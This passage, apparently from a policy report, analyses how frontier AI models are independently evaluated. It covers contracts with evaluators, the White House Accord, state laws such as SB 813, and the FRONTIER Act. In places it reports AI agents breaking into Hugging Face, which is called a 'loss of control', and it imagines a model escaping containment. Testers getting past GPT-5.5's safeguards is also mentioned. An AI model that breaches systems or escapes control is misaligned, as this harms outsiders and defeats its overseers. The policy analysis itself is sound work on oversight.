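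The summer exercise also shows that a finding with no legal force can lead to repairs. But OpenAI had its own reasons to fix its monitoring, and companies find it harder to act on a finding when the remedy is to delay a profitable product.

Time is another limit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for two days at first and six in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

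Most of these arrangements end when they expire. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions, but they have not settled the details. An evaluator can also withdraw or refuse to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released the model that month. If the law had required Apollo's approval, declining would have delayed the release. Under a contract, the main effect of declining is that readers know not to assume Apollo was satisfied.

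Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access publicly. Some restrictions may be justified, since an evaluator may later work for a rival and leaked model details could help attackers. thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but insists that they fall short of Altman's pledge. A court is unlikely to decide whether they do, because his pledge set no enforceable terms.

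### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord as two pages long, including the signature page. The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

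1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent it from getting into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
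4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

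Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it contains no penalties, supervising agency or government certification (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*). It also doesn't establish a common auditor or test method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her reading of the text is correct.

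The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day it should announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

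The dates make the pledge easier to check, since reporters can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor's job is still unclear, and so is whether Transluce's six-week review of some of OpenAI's tests is enough under the text. The committee that reviews compliance is also part of the company's own board.

Voluntary pledges can weaken when the government changes. In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including internal and external security testing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made some progress by then, particularly on red-teaming, but it is unclear how much they would have made without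 the pledges.

### Whether a broken pledge can create liability

A court is unlikely to treat the Accord as a contract, because nobody gave the companies anything definite in return for their promises. The Accord could still serve as evidence in a lawsuit brought on other grounds.

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Six leading companies have stated that external assessment is critical to safety, so a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have arranged it. US courts accept common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few other owners had fitted them. By the same reasoning,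 a developer that did everything in the Accord could still be negligent.

Many states also require anyone who takes on a task to protect others to perform it with reasonable care if carelessness would increase the danger or if others rely on the work. A hospital would have trouble using this rule, since it would have to show, for example, that it left out some protection because it trusted the Accord. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so an injured patient would have a better case than a power company that lost revenue.

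The evaluator's finding may help a plaintiff more than the pledge does. A developer can hardly argue that an attack was unforeseeable if an outside expert demonstrated it before the release. That risk could discourage developers from letting evaluators in, or lead them to route reports through lawyers to try to keep them confidential.

Consumer protection law deals more directly with broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. In 2014 it brought a case against TRUSTe, which certified other companies' privacy practices. TRUSTe had promised to recheck its clients every year and, according to the FTC, had failed to do so more than 1,000 times. It paid $200,000 to settle. The FTC could use the same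 approach against an AI developer that falsely claims to have passed an independent assessment, or an evaluator that claims to have done checks it skipped. A general claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to prove false.

State attorneys general have similar powers. They also have the power to demand documents, which no contract evaluator has. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

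Securities law protects investors, who must show under the main federal anti-fraud rule that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important and that they lost money as a result. Judges tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements about integrity or safety, because no sensible investor relies on such statements. The December dates could matter here because "we hired an independent auditor by 31 December" is either true or false. But any damages would go to shareholders, not to people the model harmed.

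Shareholders might also sue the directors. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee their company's most serious risks. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to the board of an ice cream maker whose products had caused fatal listeria infections, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. The Accord's board committees would formally meet that requirement. They would also leave a record of what the directors knew, which would help shareholders if the directors ignored a serious warning.

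So a pledge can have some legal force, mainly when a company follows it with specific factual claims. But these lawsuits are all slow, and most require that harm or deception has already occurred. An evaluator couldn't use any of them to get access to a model.

### Government evaluators without statutory powers

A government evaluator can depend on developers' consent much as a private one does. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Congress has directed NIST to research how to measure AI systems and to develop voluntary standards, but that mandate does not give CAISI the right to inspect a model or stop a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. A Commerce Secretary can reorganise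 the centre, as happened in 2025, when it received its present name and a stronger focus on national security. Some bills would give CAISI a statutory supervisory role.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers were able to set it up in 2023 without an Act of Parliament because the government may generally do what any person may do, such as hire researchers and sign agreements. But the government needs legislation to compel a company to hand over a model.

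In spring 2026, the institute's testers found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards. OpenAI's claim may well be true, but one of the most capable government evaluators in the world could not check it and had no power to make the company wait until it could.

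The executive order of June 2026 offers developers a voluntary 30-day review of their models. A president can't require a private company to take part unless a statute gives him that power. When the government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in the same month, Anthropic had to comply because Congress had granted the export control powers the government used. A developer may therefore take part in a voluntary review partly because it fears what the government could do under other laws. Officials gain influence, but the developer gets none of the protections that normally come with a statutory procedure, such as published criteria and a right of appeal.

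New York launched its own testing programme in November 2026, at the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a state university. More than 80 scientists will contribute, and they can use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. The state's RAISE Act will give the centre more material from January 2027, when it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It will not give the centre access to unreleased models.

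The table applies the questions from the comparison of councils to these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Founding act | What it may demand | Legal effect of a finding | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Separate contracts | What each contract grants | None beyond the contract; possible evidence in court | OpenAI, by not renewing; the evaluator, by not returning |
| White House Accord | Signed pledge | Nothing by compulsion | None directly; possible evidence in court | Any signatory, for itself |
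| CAISI | Decisions of the Commerce Department within NIST's general mandate | Nothing by compulsion | None directly; other agencies may use it | The Commerce Secretary or Congress |
| UK AI Security Institute | Decision of ministers | Nothing by compulsion | None directly; ministers may use it | Ministers |
| 30-day federal review | Executive order, 2026 | Nothing by compulsion | None directly; other agencies may use it | The president |
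| New York's centre | State programme at a public university | Nothing by compulsion; it reads public disclosures | None directly; it informs officials | The state |

Government evaluators have some advantages. They can draw on classified information about attackers and warn a ministry or a power company directly, without going through the press. They also depend less than a small non-profit does on any one developer's goodwill.

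### Antitrust law and joint safety standards

Developers could try to make up for the missing statute by agreeing on common rules and enforcing them on one another. An existing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, might do this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The companies control it, so it is an industry body rather than a multi-stakeholder one. The Forum publishes safety practices and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't license models or punish developers.

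A standard that competing AI developers agree on through an evaluation body could violate the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh a joint standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they are far less tolerant of agreements to limit output or boycott a rival. A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

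*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a safety standard can harm a competitor. The society, a non-profit, published a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. Hydrolevel sold a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its leading rival was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman arranged for the society to receive a question about such devices, and the chairman sent a reply that implied Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The rival's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the men had used the authority it gave them, even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

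In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a private association's electrical code, which many governments adopted. They recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by four votes. The steel makers argued that they were in effect petitioning government, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association had no official authority and its decision-makers included companies with a financial interest in the result. The Court did accept that private standards can benefit consumers if procedural rules prevent such companies from biasing how the standards are set.

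An AI developer with a cheaper or openly available model could be in the same position as Hydrolevel or the plastic-pipe maker. If the largest companies adopted a test that only their own safeguards could pass and persuaded cloud providers not to host models that failed, the excluded developer would have a serious claim, even if the test were scientifically sound. Publishing test methods that anyone may use or ignore carries little risk by comparison.

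An agreement to slow down would be riskier still, because a joint delay in releasing products looks like a limit on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who agreed to delay releases because racing each other is unsafe would face the same objection.

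The White House's involvement in the Accord doesn't remove the antitrust risk. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices and had gone along with it. The Court said that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain it. The signatories' meetings on best practices are probably lawful as long as each company remains free to decide what it releases. The meetings would be harder to defend if the group began to discipline members or exclude outsiders.

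A 2004 US statute limits the antitrust liability of standards organisations that have open and balanced procedures, decide by consensus and allow appeals. If such an organisation notifies the government of its work, it generally faces single instead of triple damages. The statute doesn't protect the companies that take part. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but competitors can still sue.

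One proposal for reducing the risk is to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 708 allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors if conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a model that can attack power stations would probably meet that test.

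The government would first consult the Attorney General and the FTC. Officials and companies would then draft the agreement at meetings chaired by a federal official. Before the agreement could take effect, the Attorney General would have to find that no plan with less effect on competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. If a company were later sued, it could use the agreement as a defence for actions within its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored an agreement of this kind in 2020 so that companies could coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic.

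This could let developers agree on a common evaluator, or even on a short delay after a serious finding. But it would only remove an obstacle, and companies could still refuse to join or could leave. The protection expires after a limited period unless the government renews it, and the sponsoring officials would choose which problems deserve an agreement. The statute allows people from outside industry to take part but reserves no places for them, so the result could easily be a private arrangement between the administration and the largest developers.

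### The finding under contract

Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical case, who got past the model's safeguards, works under terms like Transluce's. A week before release, the model is still internal-only, so the evaluator may not publish the result. The restriction would presumably end when the model goes on sale, so hospitals and power companies could learn of the weakness only once attackers also had access to the model. Even then, the developer could ask the evaluator to remove the details, which would be sensible for dangerous technical details.

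The evaluator's best course is to go to the developer's board committee at once. If the committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's can, it can impose the month's delay that the better filter needs. Its members might decide well, even though they would be hearing a technical dispute at short notice while the company's executives warned them about a rival's release. If the company had signed the Accord, its committee would have a written duty to see that identified problems are fixed, but no deadline.

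An evaluator who went to the press instead could face a lawsuit and lose access to the developer and perhaps to others. Telling the government is safer, but federal trade secret law protects people who disclose a secret to an official in confidence only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Weak safeguards may not violate any law, unless the developer has departed from a safety policy that a state requires it to follow.

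If the developer had volunteered the model for the 30-day federal review, officials would already have it and could repeat the evaluator's test. They could warn hospitals privately and press the company to wait, but to force it to wait they would need a power from another statute, such as an export control law. Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreigners, not to protect Americans from unsafe products.

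The developer might say that it would gladly wait if its rival did the same. The two companies can't safely agree to that by phone, and an agreement under the Defense Production Act would take much longer than a week to arrange. So the developer would have to decide alone, and it might well release on schedule.

If an attacker later used the model to shut down a hospital, injured patients could sue and their lawyers could demand the evaluator's report. The developer would then have to persuade a jury that no ordinary attacker could have used the evaluator's methods, even though one apparently had.

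## Private verifiers designated or licensed by government

The jury in that lawsuit would have to decide whether the evaluator was competent and how much weight its report deserved. A legislature can settle part of this in advance by having an agency decide which private evaluators are qualified and attach a legal effect to their findings. The evaluators keep their own staff, clients and premises.

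The agency first publishes criteria, usually on expertise, methods and independence. It then designates or licenses evaluators that apply and show how they meet the criteria. Approved evaluators report to the agency periodically, and the agency can suspend or end their approval if it finds bad work or a conflict of interest. Many US states approve private garages for compulsory vehicle inspections in much the same way.

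### Oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission of officials and outside appointees to license several private bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. Participation would be voluntary. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits in tort (the law of negligence and similar civil wrongs) for harm that others caused by misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

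Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the power grid. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argues that AI developers need similar protection because intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable. He also thinks courts are badly suited to writing safety standards, because judges and juries without technical knowledge would write them in whatever order cases arrived, and plaintiffs would sue the company with the most money. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims.

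One weakness in the comparison is that a developer can train a model to refuse fraudsters and can watch for suspicious use, while a phone company can't build such refusals into its lines. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his proposal, the private bodies' standards would replace that regulation, so victims would give up their claims in return for safeguards that depend on how demanding those standards are.

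Developers would prefer a lenient certifier. To counter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip the liability shield from every developer it had certified. A careful company would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. This would probably work if there were many small certifiers. But if most of the industry used the same one, the commission might well hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose nearly every leading developer to lawsuits at once.

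The shield wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders, which is close to what happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Ball drew on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which companies may choose their regulator but must have one. Ball's proposal makes having a regulator optional, so that private oversight has to offer developers something they prefer to ordinary tort law.

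### How SB 813 lost its shield

Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored a similar bill in California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs, for three years at a time. An applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Attorney General could accept or reject the plan but not change it. The bill required each MRO to review its own board, funding and civil society representation every year but, despite the name, didn't divide the MRO's governing seats among stakeholders.

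A certificate was a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. This went well beyond Ball's proposal because it protected reckless developers and the businesses that used their products. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that puts a certified self-driving system on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The Attorney General could punish the MRO afterwards, but this would not help the family, because the defence depended on whether the system held a certificate when the injury happened.

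Consumer lawyers objected that courts could already consider a developer's compliance with good standards. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet complained that MROs would leave out industry. Fathom had its own interest, having told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with admissible evidence.

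The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes how the bill had changed by June 2026. A seven-member commission would write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with state law and one for safety well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the upper tier. Two seats would go to businesses that develop or use AI, and the others to an academic, the accounting profession, civil society, workers and the Attorney General. The Governor would originally have picked five members. After the advocacy group Encode objected, McNerney agreed to let the two houses of the legislature choose the civil society and worker members.

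This was the only version of the bill in which a multi-stakeholder body would have set the standards. The Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people couldn't master standards for medicine, transport, finance and every other field that uses AI. It also pointed out that the bill didn't say whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure.

The legislature then removed the commission from the bill. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, but the summary above it still describes the commission.

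| Version | Who approves evaluators | Who sets the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Each MRO | A certificate defeats all claims except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney General | Each MRO, above a baseline set by regulation | A certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of due care |
| Amendments agreed by July 2026 | A state agency, on the commission's criteria | The commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
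| Law of September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Unclear | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### The law California enacted

New sections 8898 to 8898.4 of the Government Code take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria, so California may have no IVOs in 2027.

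An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO's operations and management must be independent of the developer it assesses. The developer may pay the IVO reasonable market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result, though critics regard such payment as a conflict in itself. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, covering failings such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

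The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults others on a list, including labour, consumer and civil society organisations, "as appropriate". Workers and civil society would each have had a vote on the commission, but the enacted law guarantees them no place in the working groups and gives nobody outside the agency a vote on the criteria.

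The law expressly makes using an IVO voluntary for developers, and it gives IVOs no right to see a model or a document. Each IVO has to send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, changes to its funding and governance, and changes to the information in its application, but it doesn't have to report what it found in any model.

In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that someone audited the system under a standard "identified" under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A judge can't dismiss the audit as irrelevant or treat it as deciding the case, though other rules of evidence still apply. This probably changes little, because a California court would normally have treated a competent audit as relevant anyway. Either side can use this rule, since an injured person can rely on an audit that found problems.

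The provision also fits poorly with the rest of the law. It covers any audit that follows an identified standard, even if the auditor isn't an IVO. It is unclear which standards qualify. The commission would have published standards for AI systems, but the agency only has to "identify and consider" existing ones when it writes the criteria for IVOs. A court may have to decide whether every standard the agency considers counts as identified.

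For now, the main benefit of designation is reputation, which has some value to a business looking for an assessor. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the law was a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but welcomed California's laws as a step in the right direction.

### A registry, a pilot and a compulsory audit

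Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Registration holds auditors to these standards, whereas designation under SB 813 is a judgement that an auditor is good at assessing risk. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected an earlier draft, which also let the public report misconduct by auditors, to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

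Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot programme, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy, a research centre at the University of Connecticut, must evaluate the programme and make recommendations. The cap keeps the department's work manageable, and the evaluation will give legislators some evidence before they decide whether to expand the programme.

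Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, starting in 2028, of companies that build large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the version the Illinois legislature passed, the auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

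The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has few of either. Business groups in California, opposing a version of AB 1405, called the field "virtually non-existent". California's law might help, because a developer could hire a California IVO to show that its auditor was competent, though Illinois wouldn't have to accept that as proof. Neither state requires the auditor to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a dangerous model.

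### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give licensed IVOs that task. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026. A month earlier, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a draft of a broader bill under which CAISI would have licensed the IVOs. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them instead.

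The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It sorts their developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the previous one.

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Every year it would hire an outside auditor, who needs no licence, to check that it had followed the framework.
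- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO.

The IVO would decide whether the framework and the developer's other precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might help someone build a weapon, or it might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

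This is a lot to expect of a private organisation. Tests can measure how often a model helps an attacker, but deciding how many medical discoveries would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is a political judgement. The Constitution may limit how far Congress can delegate that judgement to a private party.

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete or if a model it had verified failed. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, which gives IVOs a good reason to record problems in writing.

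A licensed IVO would have a right to the access that Transluce and Apollo had to negotiate with OpenAI. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request, subject only to narrow security and confidentiality rules. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO another seven to say whether it was adequate. A redacted version of the report would be made public within 30 days of the developer receiving it. Refusing access or missing a deadline could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

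The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase may refer to corrective action by the IVO. The requirement to retain an IVO might also start late, because the deadline is a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, even the largest developers would have no IVO.

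The bill also shields verifiers, but not developers, from liability. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that resulted from wilful misconduct, and then only with clear and convincing evidence. Without the shield, small evaluators could hardly take on this work, because one mistake might bring claims for billions of dollars. But the shield also removes one reason to be careful and leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for a poor assessment.

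Only the government could stop a model. If the Secretary of Commerce made a preliminary determination that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The developer could get a hearing within the department and challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

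No federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one against Mythos and Fable in June 2026 would be open to challenge if that risk was a substantial reason for it. The government would probably try to rely on a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

States could no longer adopt or enforce rules that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Illinois audit requirement would probably be preempted, though the state could argue that an obligation older than the federal act isn't "new". SB 813 would probably survive because it imposes no obligations on developers. General negligence law would remain in force, so injured people could still sue.

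If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Direct review by a government agency

Some people want officials to decide whether a model is safe enough, as the FDA does for drugs. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The most powerful models would have to be tested for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and those that fell short would be barred from release or withdrawn. Consumer and children's groups had earlier opposed the first version of SB 813, arguing that legislators should regulate AI developers like the makers of other dangerous products rather than hand the state's authority to private organisations.

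An agency has the advantages of any government evaluator, such as access to classified information, and it doesn't need to win clients. Voters can also hold somebody responsible for its decisions, and legislators can give it powers they would be reluctant to give a private company, such as the power to stop a sale.

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and impose one approach on a varied industry, whereas competing private bodies could try different methods. Government salaries also make it hard to hire people who can test a frontier model, although non-profit evaluators have a similar problem.

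In practice the two approaches overlap. Amodei proposes that qualified third parties do the testing, and the FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and congressional investigators partly blamed weak FAA oversight of that arrangement. Even an agency with full legal power over a product needs enough experts to notice when someone else has tested it badly, and so would the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act.

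### The legal effects of a certificate

A favourable assessment can do very different things for a developer in law. From weakest to strongest, the possible effects are these.

1. No legal effect: the certificate may reassure customers, insurers and government buyers, but a court or regulator can ignore it.
2. Evidence: a court considers the assessment along with everything else, as under SB 813.
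3. Rebuttable presumption: the court assumes that a certified developer took due care until the plaintiff shows otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove a lack of care, so a presumption that gives way to ordinary contrary evidence, like the one McNerney accepted in 2025, adds little. One that only strong evidence could overcome would be worth much more.
4. Liability shield: the certificate blocks some claims altogether. Ball's version covers misuse by others and could stop at a threshold such as $500 million in damage, while the first SB 813 covered nearly all injuries and property damage.
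5. Condition of release: a developer can't put the model on the market without the certificate. Amodei's proposal would work roughly like this, as does European Union law for some products, which private testers called notified bodies assess.

The FRONTIER Act is hard to place in this order. It requires the largest developers to be assessed, but a good assessment doesn't protect them in court and a bad one doesn't automatically delay a release.

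A mistaken certificate does more damage as its legal effect grows. When the certificate is only evidence, a jury that finds it unconvincing can disregard it. Under a liability shield, the injured person bears the loss from the verifier's mistake. If a model can't be released without a certificate, an overcautious verifier can also do harm by keeping a safe and useful model off the market.

### The finding in California and under the FRONTIER Act

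If, in 2028 or later, an independent verification organization (IVO) designated by California got past a model's safeguards, its access to the model and its freedom to disclose the finding would still depend on its contract with the developer. The developer could also release the model on schedule.

If patients sued after an attack, they could use the audit against the developer, as they could any evaluator's report. The developer could cite the same audit to show that it had the model checked, and might introduce a more favourable one from another IVO. The jury would weigh all the audits. The main difference from an ordinary contract is that an IVO could lose its designation if it toned down its conclusion to keep a client.

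Under the FRONTIER Act, if an IVO determines that a top-tier developer's safeguards, which it had earlier judged acceptable, no longer are, it has seven days to report this to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer then has another seven days to describe its response. If the IVO makes this determination a week before a model's release, the model could be on sale before the developer has to respond.

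Under a faster procedure, an IVO that determines that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Because the risk must be foreseeable and material, the developer's best argument would be that no ordinary attacker could use the evaluator's methods. Its argument about the rival's release would be weaker, because the bill's exception for publicly available information covers only what the public can already get from sources other than AI models of this kind.

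If the Secretary agreed with the IVO, a provisional order could hold the model back for 45 days, longer than the month the developer needs for a better filter. A partial order could let hospitals and power companies use the model in the meantime to find their own weaknesses. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. Until there was a final order, the developer could bring only a constitutional claim in court.

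The Secretary could also decide to do nothing, and the IVO might hesitate to make the referral. Its immunity applies to claims over a catastrophe that has happened, so almost nobody could sue it for missing the danger. But the immunity doesn't appear to cover the developer's claim for sales lost because of a false alarm.

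## Self-regulation under a government supervisor and the proposals for AI

A verifier worried about raising a false alarm would be safer if a binding rule already stated what a model's safeguards must withstand. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of that judgement to the verifier. A government-supervised self-regulatory organisation would write such rules in advance, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for stockbrokers. In 2026 Google, the head of Google DeepMind and, reportedly, the Treasury Secretary backed a similar body for frontier AI.

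### How FINRA's rules come to bind brokers

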